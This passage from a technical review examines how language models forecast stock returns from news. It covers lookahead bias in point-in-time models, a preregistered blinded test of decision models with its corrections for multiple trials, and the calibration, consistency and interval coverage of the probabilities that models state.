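The premium would also be positive if neither model had any information about the future. If each label equals the news's true meaning plus an independent error of the same size, averaging the two labels cancels some of the error. The regression would then give both models equal weight, and β₂, which is that weight, would be between half and all of the slope that either model has on its own. DatedGPT's separate slopes are 0.443 and 0.617, so a β₂ of 0.472 is about what two such models could produce.

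The correlation between the two sets of labels, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.56. The earlier models' labels would also improve a forecast that already used the 2024 model's labels, and future knowledge can't explain that improvement. The direct comparison, 28.3 against 33.0, is therefore the better estimate of the inflation.

Even that estimate may partly reflect better language ability. Average scores on general language tests rose from 39.4% for the 2013 model to 41.8% for the 2024 one. Yan and colleagues consider data quality an unlikely cause, partly because PIT-4B's yearly versions performed steadily after 2014. Another study, which Brini summarizes, compared models on news from the same period and found no evidence that a newer model predicted returns better than the one it replaced. This makes knowledge of later events a more likely explanation for DatedGPT's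 gain. Running the 2016 and 2024 versions of DatedGPT on headlines from 2025 and 2026, which neither could have memorized, would test this directly.

### Portfolios from PIT-4B

Kelly and colleagues tested PIT-4B's embeddings on Dow Jones articles from 2014 to May 2020, using the portfolio method of the "pure news" study. They embedded each year's articles with the model version from the previous December. The Sharpe ratios were roughly 1.0 to 1.5, compared with 0.7 for ChronoGPT. Using the final version for every year gave similar results, so training on future text again brought no clear benefit.

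Six years of monthly returns are too few to measure small differences, since the standard error of each Sharpe ratio is about 0.4. The instruction-tuned copies earned 11.3% a year that the final copy's portfolio did not explain, while the final copy earned 4.5% a year that theirs did not explain, which was only weakly significant. Kelly and colleagues suggest that later text may change embeddings without making them more useful for predicting returns, because the models are trained to predict the next word, but they say they have no rigorous theory of this.

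PIT-4B's advantage over ChronoGPT is better supported. Portfolios based on either version of ChronoGPT earned no significant return beyond PIT-4B's portfolios, while those based on PIT-4B's instruction-tuned copies earned 13% to 14% beyond ChronoGPT's. But the models differ in training text as well as size, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of more parameters.

### Why other tests find larger effects

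These results seem hard to reconcile with those from recall tests and trading agents. To make the estimates comparable, the table expresses each as the share of the apparent result that future knowledge might explain.

| Test | Use of the model | Possible share from future knowledge | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead Propensity, Gao and colleagues | Llama with 70 billion parameters, prompted | About a third of the effect | Larger price moves where recall is high |
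| *Profit Mirage* | GPT-4o running trading agents | 50% to 72% of the return | A different market period |
| ChronoGPT against ordinary models | 1.5 billion parameters, prompted | At most 38% to 46% of the Sharpe ratio | Language ability |
| DatedGPT, earlier and later copies | 1.3 billion parameters, prompted | 12% to 14% of the effect or Sharpe ratio | Chance, or a better 2024 model |
| ChronoBERT and PIT-4B | Embeddings | About zero | Too little data to detect a small effect |

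The studies disagree partly because their designs differ. The recall test and the trading-agent comparison don't use point-in-time models as a control, so their estimates may be too high. The rest of the disagreement could reflect real differences in how much a model can recall and use.

The best-supported difference is between prompts and embeddings. Brini argues that a prompted model can state what it read about an outcome, while a regression on embeddings can use only what the vectors contain. PIT-4B fits this pattern, because future text improved its results with prompts but not with embeddings. That comparison isn't clean, since one test used daily headlines and the other used monthly averages of articles. When He and colleagues prompted every yearly copy of ChronoGPT, however, the last one had no general advantage on past news. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu argue that embeddings contain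 memories too, but their evidence comes from economic indicators that change slowly. Nobody has yet settled the question by testing one model both ways on the same news.

Seeing company names and dates probably makes it easier for a model to retrieve outcomes from its training data, but none of these comparisons tests this. The agents in *Profit Mirage* were given the stock's name and the trading date, while DatedGPT received a headline without a separate date. Repeating the DatedGPT test with the date added to the prompt, and again with company names removed, would show how much each affects the results.

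The effect of model size is also conjecture. A model with 1.3 billion parameters probably can't store the daily moves of thousands of stocks. GPT-4o, however, recalled many index levels and share prices closely. If so, the small inflation in DatedGPT understates the problem for the much larger models that most news studies use. Brini, whose largest model has 149 million parameters, leaves open whether the effect grows with size.

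Testing that would require earlier and later versions of a large model with the same design. Kelly and colleagues needed about 28,000 GPU-hours to train PIT-4B. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 70 billion would take about 470,000 GPU-hours on the same trillion tokens, and ordinary models of that size train on many times more text. Until someone runs this test, a finding of "modest" bias applies only to small models and embeddings. It doesn't establish that bias is modest in backtests that query a large chatbot about famous companies on dates before the chatbot's training cutoff.

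## A blinded test with the analysis fixed in advance

A model that has seen no text from the future can still produce a misleading backtest if researchers try many versions of it and report the best. The standard remedy in other sciences is preregistration, which means writing down the hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the results. Financial researchers rarely preregister, but Dehkordi and colleagues did so for a test of language models on news about S&P 500 companies from July 2024 to July 2026. Their own model looked good in two validation quarters, but its score fell by about two thirds in the blinded test.

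### The OLIVIA protocol

They call their procedure OLIVIA, after the initials of its six safeguards:

- One-time unblinding: a program kept the 2026 prices locked until the plan was final, then released the outcomes only to the planned analyses.
- Look-ahead-free states (the documents the models read): every input carries the time at which it became public, and an unclear time counts as a late one.
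- Identity masking: a program replaced names and dates with neutral words and deleted every mention of a price move. Earnings and revenue figures stayed in, because they are the news.
- Validation-only selection: the researchers chose models, filters and thresholds on 2025 data.
- Immutable plan: they recorded a hash of the plan and the code. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file changes it. Later changes could only go into a dated log.
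- Audit trail: the program logged every variant that they tried.

The blinding still depended on the researchers' restraint. They wrote the plan on October 24, 2026 and froze it four days later, when the 2026 prices had been public for months. A hash shows that nobody changed the plan after the freeze, but not what the researchers already knew. Five of them had written an earlier study of the same news feed, *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026), which measured average price reactions up to 2026. That study probably helped them little, because it didn't test whether any model could forecast.

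Departures from a registered plan are normal, provided that researchers disclose them, according to the template for reporting deviations in the Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg*. Dehkordi and colleagues disclose several. They planned to train their model three times from different random starting points but trained it once because they lacked computing power. They also set four checks for commercial models, one of which limited how often a model could recognize a masked company. All six finalists failed, but the researchers kept three and labeled them as comparisons.

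Several authors work for AI and trading firms. Parvini and Arman Khaledian are at Zanista AI, which sells the news feed used in the study. Kargarzadeh is at TailState Intelligence, which prepared the data, and Ghatak is at Increase Alpha, which has its own AI trading system. A company that sells news to traders would presumably prefer to find that trading on the news makes money, so these ties make a negative result more believable. Anthropic's Claude ran the analysis and drafted the paper under the authors' direction.

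### From masked news to a forecast

A learned filter first selected 30% of the company-days with news. In validation, it selected 43.5% of the company-days with a large price reaction, only somewhat more than the 30% a random choice would select. The test period had 13,748 selected company-days over 140 trading days, or about 98 a day.

For each one, the models received up to six masked news items, with a description of the company's sector, size and recent performance and of the market. They had to say how the stock would do against the market and its sector over the next five trading days, once investors had absorbed the news. There were nine possible answers, from a very large fall to a very large rise. The main models are decision models, which output a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The forecast is

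N = Σ pₖmₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of answer k and mₖ is the size of that move, measured in typical daily moves of the stock (0, ±0.75, ±1.5, ±2.5 or ±3.5). A model that gives 50% to no change, 30% to +0.75 and 20% to +1.5 forecasts a rise of 0.525 typical daily moves. Although the question covers five days, the main score is the IC with the first day's abnormal move.

The researchers made their own model, Laya-Fin, by training the freely downloadable decision model Laya further on a year of news and the returns that followed. They compared it with the original Laya, three commercial decision models (d1-ultra, span-02 and drex-v2.0) and several simpler forecasts. As a control, they trained an older network the same way, but it gave almost the same answer for every event, so the study can't show what the extra training achieved.

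### The fall from validation to test

| Forecast | Full day, Oct.–Dec. 2025 | Full day, 2026 test | Overnight, 2026 test | After the open, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Original Laya | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.037 | −0.017 |
| d1-ultra | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| span-02 | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| drex-v2.0 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.002 |
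| Chat-style model, cutoff April 2024, about 2,000 test events | 0.052 | 0.001 | | |
| Ridge regression on news embeddings | 0.002 | 0.004 | | |
| Prices, volume and size only | 0.004 | −0.003 | | |
| News vendor's sentiment labels | 0.087 | 0.047 | | |
| News vendor's topic tags | 0.108 | 0.055 | | |

All figures are average daily ICs. Laya-Fin also scored 0.055 in the third quarter of 2025, but the researchers used that quarter to decide when to stop training it.

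Its test IC of 0.020 is 1.67 standard errors above zero. Dividing each IC by its t-statistic gives a standard error of about 0.018 for the last quarter of 2025 and 0.012 for the test. The standard error of the difference is √(0.018² + 0.012²), or about 0.022, so the fall of 0.045 in IC between the two periods is about 2.1 standard errors.

That overstates the evidence for a real decline, because the researchers picked Laya-Fin for its IC, the highest among the eligible models in that quarter, and the highest score usually includes some luck. If they had chosen among three equally good models with independent errors, the highest IC would have exceeded the true IC by 0.85 standard errors on average, or about 0.015. Subtracting that leaves a fall of 0.030, about 1.4 standard errors.

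The commercial models' ICs also fell by 41% to 60% after the fourth quarter, and selection doesn't explain these drops. The researchers had chosen those models on third-quarter data, so the fourth quarter was already a fresh test for them. The drops are not independent evidence, because all the models forecast the same stocks on the same days. Either late 2025 was unusually easy to forecast or the news became less useful in 2026.

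The test doesn't prove that Laya-Fin has no skill, either. A 95% interval around its IC runs from about −0.004 to 0.044.

The news vendor's own labels scored highest on the test. Dehkordi and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because the vendor produced the labels after the fact and they may reflect how prices moved. But Kargarzadeh and colleagues say that the same feed has labeled sentiment day by day since early 2024, and that only the event tags in their study came later. Same-day labels can also reflect earlier price moves, because some articles only explain a move that has already happened. In the earlier study, stocks with earnings news had moved an average of 1.41% in the direction of the news over the publication day and the five days before it. Counting only the first report of each story reduced this to 1.02%, so follow-up articles had inflated the figure by more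 than a third.

### Five hypotheses, none supported

The plan named five primary hypotheses about Laya-Fin.

| Prediction | Estimate | p-value | After correction for five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IC is higher with the overnight move than with the move after the open | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| The IC with the move after the open is positive | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Moves that the news justifies continue, and other moves reverse | −0.044 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
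| The model's verdict on the day's reaction improves forecasts of the next week | 0.0038 (gain in IC) | 0.054 | 0.27 |
| News improves forecasts of the size of the day's move | 0.0012 (gain in R²) | 0.22 | 0.85 |

Holm's method corrects the p-values by multiplying the smallest by five, the next smallest by four and so on. If a result is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

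The paper's best-known result, that the opening price already reflects the news, therefore comes from the comparison models. For d1-ultra, the overnight IC exceeds the IC after the open by 0.075 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.109), which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the commercial models had failed the checks, so under the plan's rules the finding applies only to the models tested.

The overnight IC is also only partly a forecast. The models read the news at 9:15 a.m., but pre-market trading starts at 4:00, so part of the move had already happened. The IC for d1-ultra was 0.115 when the latest article appeared between 8:00 and 9:15, 0.061 when it appeared between 4:00 and 8:00, and an insignificant 0.024 when it was older. Late articles may contain more important news. Their tone may also reflect a price move already under way, even after the masking program has deleted the numbers.

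The third hypothesis asks whether a model can tell an overreaction from an underreaction. After the close, the researchers fitted

next week's move = a + b × N + c × day's move,

plus averages for each day and size group. If traders underreact to news, b should be positive, and if they overreact to everything else, c should be negative. For Laya-Fin, b was −0.044 and c was −0.015, neither significant. The readings of d1-ultra did no better. It gave 5,021 events a forecast that made the day's move look like an underreaction, and those stocks had on average moved against the news. Twenty trading days later they still stood 1.04 typical daily moves on the wrong side of their starting price. The simplest explanation is that the market had judged the news better than the model.

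News also explained very little of individual stocks' daily moves. d1-ultra's readings of all the day's news explained 0.82% of the variation that remained after removing market and sector moves, and Laya-Fin's explained 0.25%. When d1-ultra also saw the stock's move and had to explain it, its readings explained 15.8%. That gap is a good reason to distrust market commentary that explains moves after the fact.

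### Patterns found after the unblinding

After unblinding the outcomes, the researchers looked for cases where the signal was stronger. These results are exploratory because nobody had predicted them in the plan.

The clearest exploratory finding concerns the 1,128 test events with a scheduled earnings report. On earnings days, Laya-Fin's IC was 0.125 and 0.106 in the two validation quarters and 0.134 in the test. On the other test events it was 0.013, so the drop from validation to test came from the days without earnings reports. The pattern is more credible than most exploratory findings because it held in three separate periods, and it makes sense, since earnings news is important and easy to read. It still offers little to trade on, because d1-ultra's IC on earnings days was 0.238 with the overnight move but 0.034 with the move after the open.

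In a wider search, the researchers examined 75 combinations of a model and a condition, such as news type or publication time, to find where forecasts of the move after the open worked best. A combination passed if its effect was at least one standard error above zero in both validation quarters and at least two standard errors above zero in the pooled data. Eight passed, and trading rules built on them had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in the last quarter of 2025. In the 2026 data, five of the eight effects changed sign and the other three were small.

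A worthless combination has about a 1.5% chance of passing that rule, so 75 of them should produce about one pass. Eight passed, probably far more than expected because the combinations overlap. A lucky run in one group of stocks improves the results of every combination that includes those stocks.

### Why 545 trials raise the bar

The deflated Sharpe ratio is a formal correction for this kind of search. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, replace the usual benchmark of zero with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

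SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The score itself is a probability:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

T is the number of days and SR is the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio. The skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ adjust for returns that aren't normally distributed, such as those of a strategy with many small gains and a few large losses. Researchers usually want a result above 0.95.

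For a test of 139 days, like this one, the benchmark rises with the number of trials as follows.

| Trials | Annual Sharpe ratio expected from the best worthless strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.4 |
| 545 | 4.2 |
| 1,620 | 4.6 |

The log held 545 trials when the researchers evaluated their planned strategies, and 1,620 after the exploratory work. Gencay points out that, as the first row implies, someone who registers one hypothesis and tests only that one faces almost no correction for the number of trials.

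Gencay also gives an example of the method working as intended. A language model proposed a hundred trading strategies based on prices and volume, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021. With 102 recorded trials, the benchmark was 1.21, and the deflated score was 0.86, below the 0.95 threshold. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding all the stocks.

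In that example, the search and the score used the same data. Dehkordi and colleagues did nearly all their searching on 2025 data and then scored a few planned strategies on 2026 data, so a benchmark based on all 545 trials is probably too strict for those strategies. Many of the trials were also variations on one another. The formula assumes independent trials, so for correlated ones the benchmark is an upper bound, as *VST* (2026) notes about its own search through 852 portfolios. The choice of benchmark hardly matters for Dehkordi and colleagues, because trading costs alone were enough to make almost all their strategies fail.

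### Results after costs

Each strategy bought some stocks, sold others short and hedged the rest of its market exposure with an index fund. The table uses an assumed trading cost of 10 basis points per side.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio before costs | After costs | Break-even cost per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin, open to close | 0.35 | −6.03 | 0.5 basis points |
| Laya-Fin, most confident forecasts, open to next day's close | 1.88 | −0.38 | 8.3 |
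| d1-ultra, open to close | 0.10 | −6.41 | 0.1 |
| Vendor's sentiment, open to close | 0.27 | −6.24 | 0.4 |
| Laya-Fin, betting that prices converge to its estimate over a week | 0.61 | −1.98 | 2.4 |
| Betting against the day's price move, without news | 0.44 | −2.01 | 1.8 |
| Laya-Fin, only when it judges the reaction wrong | 1.69 | 1.50 | 85.1 |

The open-to-close strategies trade about 4.4 times their capital every day, so they lose 44 basis points a day to costs. Even trading on the vendor's labels, which may contain hindsight, earned almost nothing after the open.

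The convergence strategy had little to do with news. Laya-Fin's estimates were so small compared with the day's price moves that the strategy mostly bought the day's losers and sold its winners. It shared 92% of its positions with the version that ignored news.

Only the last strategy made money after costs, and it traded on only a few days, holding one stock long and one short. Its deflated score, 0.024, was the highest of any strategy. Even with a benchmark of zero instead of 4.2, its Sharpe ratio would be only about 1.1 standard errors above zero.

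The researchers also compared each strategy with 100 portfolios that traded the same events on random signals. Before costs, none of the planned strategies beat at least 95 of the 100. Kargarzadeh and colleagues show why such a comparison is useful. Betting against the tone of news about product launches and partnerships at small companies earned 15.8% a year in their sample, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. Shorting every small company that appeared in the news, regardless of tone, earned 15.9% with the same Sharpe ratio.

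### Recognizing the masked company

To check the masking, the researchers showed each model 400 masked documents from the third quarter of 2025 and asked it to pick the company for each from four of the same sector and size. They chose wrong answers with about as much news as the right one, because a guess based on news volume alone would otherwise be right 36% of the time. Matching reduced that to 28%.

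The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases, and d1-ultra scored highest. If d1-ultra guessed with 28% accuracy whenever it didn't recognize a company, it recognized about 64% of them. Choosing from four names is much easier than naming a company unprompted, but the masking still failed to hide most of the companies from d1-ultra. The original Laya scored 32%, close to the 28% expected from guessing.

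Dehkordi and colleagues doubt that memory produced the overnight signal, for three reasons. The first is that Laya barely recognized the companies but still had a positive IC overnight and none after the open, as the other models did. This is good evidence, although Laya's overnight IC was only half that of the commercial models, so memory could account for some of the difference.

Their other arguments are weaker. Restoring the company names hardly changed d1-ultra's IC with the full day's move (0.029 against 0.026), but names add little for a model that already recognizes most of the companies. The commercial models' ICs also fell between validation and test, whereas training on text from the test period should have kept them up. But all three models came out in October 2026, so their training text could have covered both periods.

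The zero IC after the open is also evidence against memorization. News stories usually report how far a stock moved by the close, so a model that had memorized them should have had some success predicting returns after the open too.

The chat-style model's stated training cutoff came before the sample, so its training data should not include these events. Its full-day IC in the test was 0.001, but about 2,000 events are too few to determine whether it has predictive skill.

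### Large companies and seven months

The sample contains only the largest US companies, so it provides no evidence about the small stocks where Lopez-Lira and Tang found their drift. Laya-Fin's result comes from a single training run, and another random starting point could have given a better or worse model.

Seven months is also a short test. The 95% interval for Laya-Fin's IC after the open runs from −0.014 to 0.037, so the test could have missed a useful signal. If stock-specific moves after the open are typically 1.5%, an IC of 0.037 would earn about 7 basis points a day per dollar of positions, before costs. Each position has to be opened and closed, so the signal would be profitable only if trading cost less than about 3.5 basis points per side.

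Testing whether memory helped the commercial models requires news published after those models were released. On October 29, 2026, the researchers registered seven hypotheses for such a test, which is to run unchanged on news published from October 22 onward. If memory helped the commercial models, their ICs should fall more than those of the simple baselines. The test will last at least three months and include the earnings season of January and February 2027. No results had been reported as of early December 2026.

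## Whether stated probabilities can be believed

The commercial models in the blinded test ranked the overnight moves of large US stocks roughly correctly, but that doesn't show whether stocks given a 70% chance of rising do rise 70% of the time. The percentages matter to anyone who uses them to size a position or to decide whether an expected gain covers the cost of a trade.

### Scoring 100 forecasts

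Suppose a model states the chance that each of 100 stocks will rise tomorrow, and uses only three values.

| Stated chance of a rise | Forecasts | Rises | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 15 points |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident.

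The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur, weighted by the number of forecasts. When a model states many different probabilities, researchers first sort them into bins. If 40% of forecasts have a gap of 0.05, 40% have a gap of 0.15 and 20% have a gap of 0.30, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. Small samples inflate the ECE, and even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.06 by chance on 100 forecasts like these.

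The Brier score and the log loss score each forecast separately. With *p* as the stated chance and *y* as 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −log(probability given to what happened)

A forecast that a stock has a 90% chance of rising gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the stock rises and 0.81 if it falls. The log loss is 0.11 for a rise and 2.30 for a fall, and it grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. Both scores are lowest, on average, when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

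The model's Brier score is 0.275 and its log loss is 0.771. Since 54 of the 100 stocks rose, a model that stated 54% for every stock would do better on both (0.248 and 0.690) and would have an ECE of zero, but it would be useless for choosing stocks. The overconfident model ranks them in the right order, because the stocks in its 90% group rose more often than those in its 70% group, which rose more often than those in its 55% group.

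### From an overstated probability to an oversized position

A forecast from the 70% group might concern a small drug company whose stock will move 20% up or down on a trial result. The Kelly criterion is a standard rule for sizing bets so that capital grows fastest in the long run. When a bet wins or loses the same amount, the rule is to risk a fraction 2*p* − 1 of capital, where *p* is the probability of winning. At 70%, the trader would risk 40% of capital by taking a position worth twice the capital. At the true 55%, the trader should risk only 10%, with a position worth half the capital.

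After 20 such trades with 11 wins and 9 losses, matching the true rate of 55%, the trader who believed the 70% has 41% of the original capital left (1.4¹¹ × 0.6⁹). The trader who used 55% is up by about 10%. Each oversized trade has a positive expected profit of 4% of capital, but the wins don't make up for the 40% losses.

A long-short portfolio that puts equal amounts into the top and bottom of a ranking avoids this problem, because it never uses the percentages.

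### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a rise or a fall,

new p = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities toward 50%, and one below 1 pushes them toward 0% or 100%. With T = 5, stated probabilities of 55%, 70% and 90% become 51%, 54% and 61%, very close to the observed frequencies.

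| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.771 | 0.54 |
| After temperature scaling, T = 5 | 0.009 | 0.247 | 0.687 | 0.54 |
| Always 54% | 0 | 0.248 | 0.690 | 0.50 |

The AUC, the chance that a stock that rose had a higher forecast than one that fell, stays at 0.54. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, make the general point that rescaling probabilities without changing their order can't change a score that depends only on order. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a model's probabilities without changing its IC.

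Choosing T = 5 after seeing the outcomes uses information that a forecaster would not have. In practice, researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on earlier forecasts, though it may not fit later ones.

With more than two possible answers, the order of the stocks can change. Suppose one stock has a 90% chance of no move and a 10% chance of a rise of 3.5 typical daily moves, so its expected rise is 0.35. Another has a 50% chance of no move and a 50% chance of a rise of 0.75, so its expected rise is 0.375. At T = 2, the first stock's probabilities become 75% and 25%, and its expected rise becomes 0.875. The second stock's forecast doesn't change, so the first stock now ranks higher.

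### Calibration in the blinded test

Vendors say the probabilities from commercial decision models are calibrated. Dehkordi and colleagues tested this on the 2026 news. They grouped the nine possible answers into a fall, little change and a rise, then compared the probability of the most likely group with how often that group matched the stock's five-day move.

| Model | ECE as stated | Log-loss skill | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
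|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin | 0.058 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.057 |
| Original Laya | 0.176 | −0.156 | 6.33 | 0.110 |
| d1-ultra | 0.260 | −0.194 | 1.95 | 0.155 |
| drex-v2.0 | 0.209 | −0.135 | not reported | not reported |
| span-02 | 0.361 | −0.460 | not reported | not reported |

The log-loss skill compares each model with one that always predicts the base rates, which are the frequencies of each group in the third quarter of 2025. A score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the model did worse than the base rates.

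Laya-Fin, which the researchers trained themselves, has the smallest error because its probabilities stay close to the base rates. It behaves much like the model that always predicts 54%, and its skill of 0.001 means that ignoring it would have made almost no difference to a user. The commercial models give probabilities further from the base rates, and those probabilities overstate how accurate the models are. d1-ultra's error of 0.260 means that its probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average. The error only falls to 0.249 when d1-ultra is scored on the first day's move instead of the five-day move.

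Temperature scaling removed about two fifths of d1-ultra's error. A single temperature shrinks every forecast by the same rule, so it can't fully correct a model that is badly overconfident on some kinds of news and only slightly on others. The temperature was also fitted to data from the third quarter of 2025. If the forecasts were less accurate in 2026, as the falling ICs suggest, they needed more shrinking than that temperature provided.

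The ECE itself is somewhat suspect. For the control network that gave nearly the same answer for every event, a temperature of 0.97 raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.048, although an adjustment that small barely changes any probability. The increase probably comes from how forecasts are grouped into bins. For example, some forecasts may have moved into a different bin, so that errors that used to cancel no longer did.

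Calibration plays little part in the other main studies of news and stocks. Ding and colleagues and Xu and Cohen report accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which use only the predicted direction. Lopez-Lira and Tang had GPT-4 answer YES, NO or UNKNOWN, so they had no probabilities to check. These are only prominent examples, so we can't tell from them how rare calibration checks are across the field.

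### Probabilities that contradict each other

Stated probabilities can be checked for consistency with each other before any outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one set of answers, the chance of a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations was 40.00%, and the chance of one between 0 and 1 was 38.33%. The chance of a return between −1 and 1 should then have been 78.33%, but the model's answer was 81.67%. Someone who could bet at those odds would be certain to profit by buying the first two outcomes and selling the third, a set of bets called a Dutch book.

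Inconsistency was measured by adjusting a set of answers until they were consistent, while keeping the largest change to any one probability as small as possible. That largest change averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216. If returns followed a bell curve, always stating the bell-curve probabilities would score about 0.205, so the models seem to have added little to what was known from how often each outcome usually occurs.

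The models normally saw only 60 days of past returns. When Andrews and Sarkar also gave GPT-OSS-120B the company's name and a news headline, its answers became significantly less consistent. Adding a note from the user saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%" had the same effect. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of them were identical. Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt removed nearly all the contradictions. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and these prompt experiments used only one model.

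### Acting only on confident forecasts

Even badly calibrated probabilities can be useful if the forecasts with higher confidence are right more often. Selective prediction means acting only on the high-confidence forecasts.

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) tested this with GPT-4o in *Out of the Black Box*. They asked the model to answer A if a news item was positive for the stock and B if it was negative. They then read off the probability the model assigned to each answer's token, as Gao and colleagues did in their recall test. They measured confidence as the distance between A's probability and one half.

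Across 100,000 Reuters items from October 2023 to December 2024, after the model's training cutoff, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, from about 51% in the least confident fifth to 64.7% in the most confident. Not all of this accuracy is forecasting skill, because the items appeared between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. but the return is measured from that morning's open, so it includes price moves that came before the news.

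The portfolio test avoids this problem because it uses overnight news to trade from the open to the close. Each month the researchers applied the confidence threshold that had worked best over the previous three months. They did the same with declared confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes after its answer.

| News used | Return per year, before costs | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
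| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High token confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| Low token confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High declared confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low declared confidence | −3.6% | −0.11 |

Dropping the 18% of news on which the model was least confident raised the Sharpe ratio by about a fifth, a statistically significant gain (t = 2.84). Filtering by the confidence the model declared didn't help. One reason is that the model writes this number after its answer, and the answer influences it. For the same article, declared confidence averaged 0.034 higher when the model had happened to write A than when it had written B.

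Trading costs would probably wipe out the profit. A return of 49.6% a year is about 20 basis points a day, which is roughly the daily cost of trading Lopez-Lira and Tang's similar portfolio at 10 basis points per round trip. The returns also depend heavily on smaller companies, whose stocks cost more to trade. The Sharpe ratio was 5.0 for the smaller half of companies and 2.4 for the larger half.

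The token probabilities are useful only for ranking. In variants of the first prompt, GPT-4o gave its chosen answer an average probability of about 98%, but even the most confident fifth of its answers were right less than 65% of the time. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza say they are not testing calibration, but these figures imply that the model overstated its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average. A model's internal activations may provide better probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of models that forecast world events, and the classifiers' probabilities were much better calibrated than the ones the models stated.

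High confidence can also mean that the model has memorized the answer. When Chen, Didisheim and Somoza asked GPT-4o for the past daily returns of stock indexes, its confidence was much higher for answers that were almost exactly right. If a backtest covers dates before the training cutoff, keeping only the confident forecasts could therefore favor memorized outcomes. Their news forecasts show no sign of this problem, since average confidence was about the same in the year before the cutoff as in the year after.

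Dehkordi and colleagues also tried selective prediction, after seeing the test results. They ranked d1-ultra's forecasts by the size of the expected move. In the top tenth, stocks moved overnight by an average of 0.93 typical daily moves in the predicted direction, compared with 0.21 for all forecasts. The pattern also held in both validation quarters. The top tenth's average is 4.4 times the overall average, and a portfolio with a tenth as many independent positions needs only about 3.2 times the profit per position to keep the same Sharpe ratio. But after the open, when a trader could act on the forecasts, the top tenth showed no significant gain.

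### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast can also take the form of a range. If a model gives 80% intervals, about 80% of outcomes should land inside them.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the next month's expected return and an 80% interval. The study used past returns and price charts, not news. Over 485 cases, the forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38% and the actual returns for the next month averaged 1.12%. Monthly returns are so noisy that the difference between forecast and actual returns isn't statistically significant in this sample, though it was in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts.

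GPT-4o's intervals contained 69.3% of outcomes, while the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns would have contained 78.0%. More returns landed above GPT-4o's intervals (19.3%) than below them (11.4%). Its upper limits were too low to include the occasional huge gains typical of single stocks.

Forecasts were still 0.56 to 0.87 points a month above the historical average after instructions to reason step by step, use a statistical model or avoid human biases. The type of chart had a larger effect. Forecasts from a chart of past returns were 1.76 points higher than forecasts from a chart of past prices covering the same history. An expected return that depends this much on the type of chart is a poor guide to how much to invest.

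Access to news doesn't seem to eliminate the overconfidence, at least outside the stock market. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, let 11 recent models search news articles before answering 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. Depending on the model, the 90% intervals contained 61.5% to 79.1% of the true values.

### Setting intervals from past errors

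Conformal prediction widens a model's intervals by an amount taken from its past errors. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe the standard version. For each past forecast with interval [L, U] and outcome y, compute

s = max(L − y, y − U),

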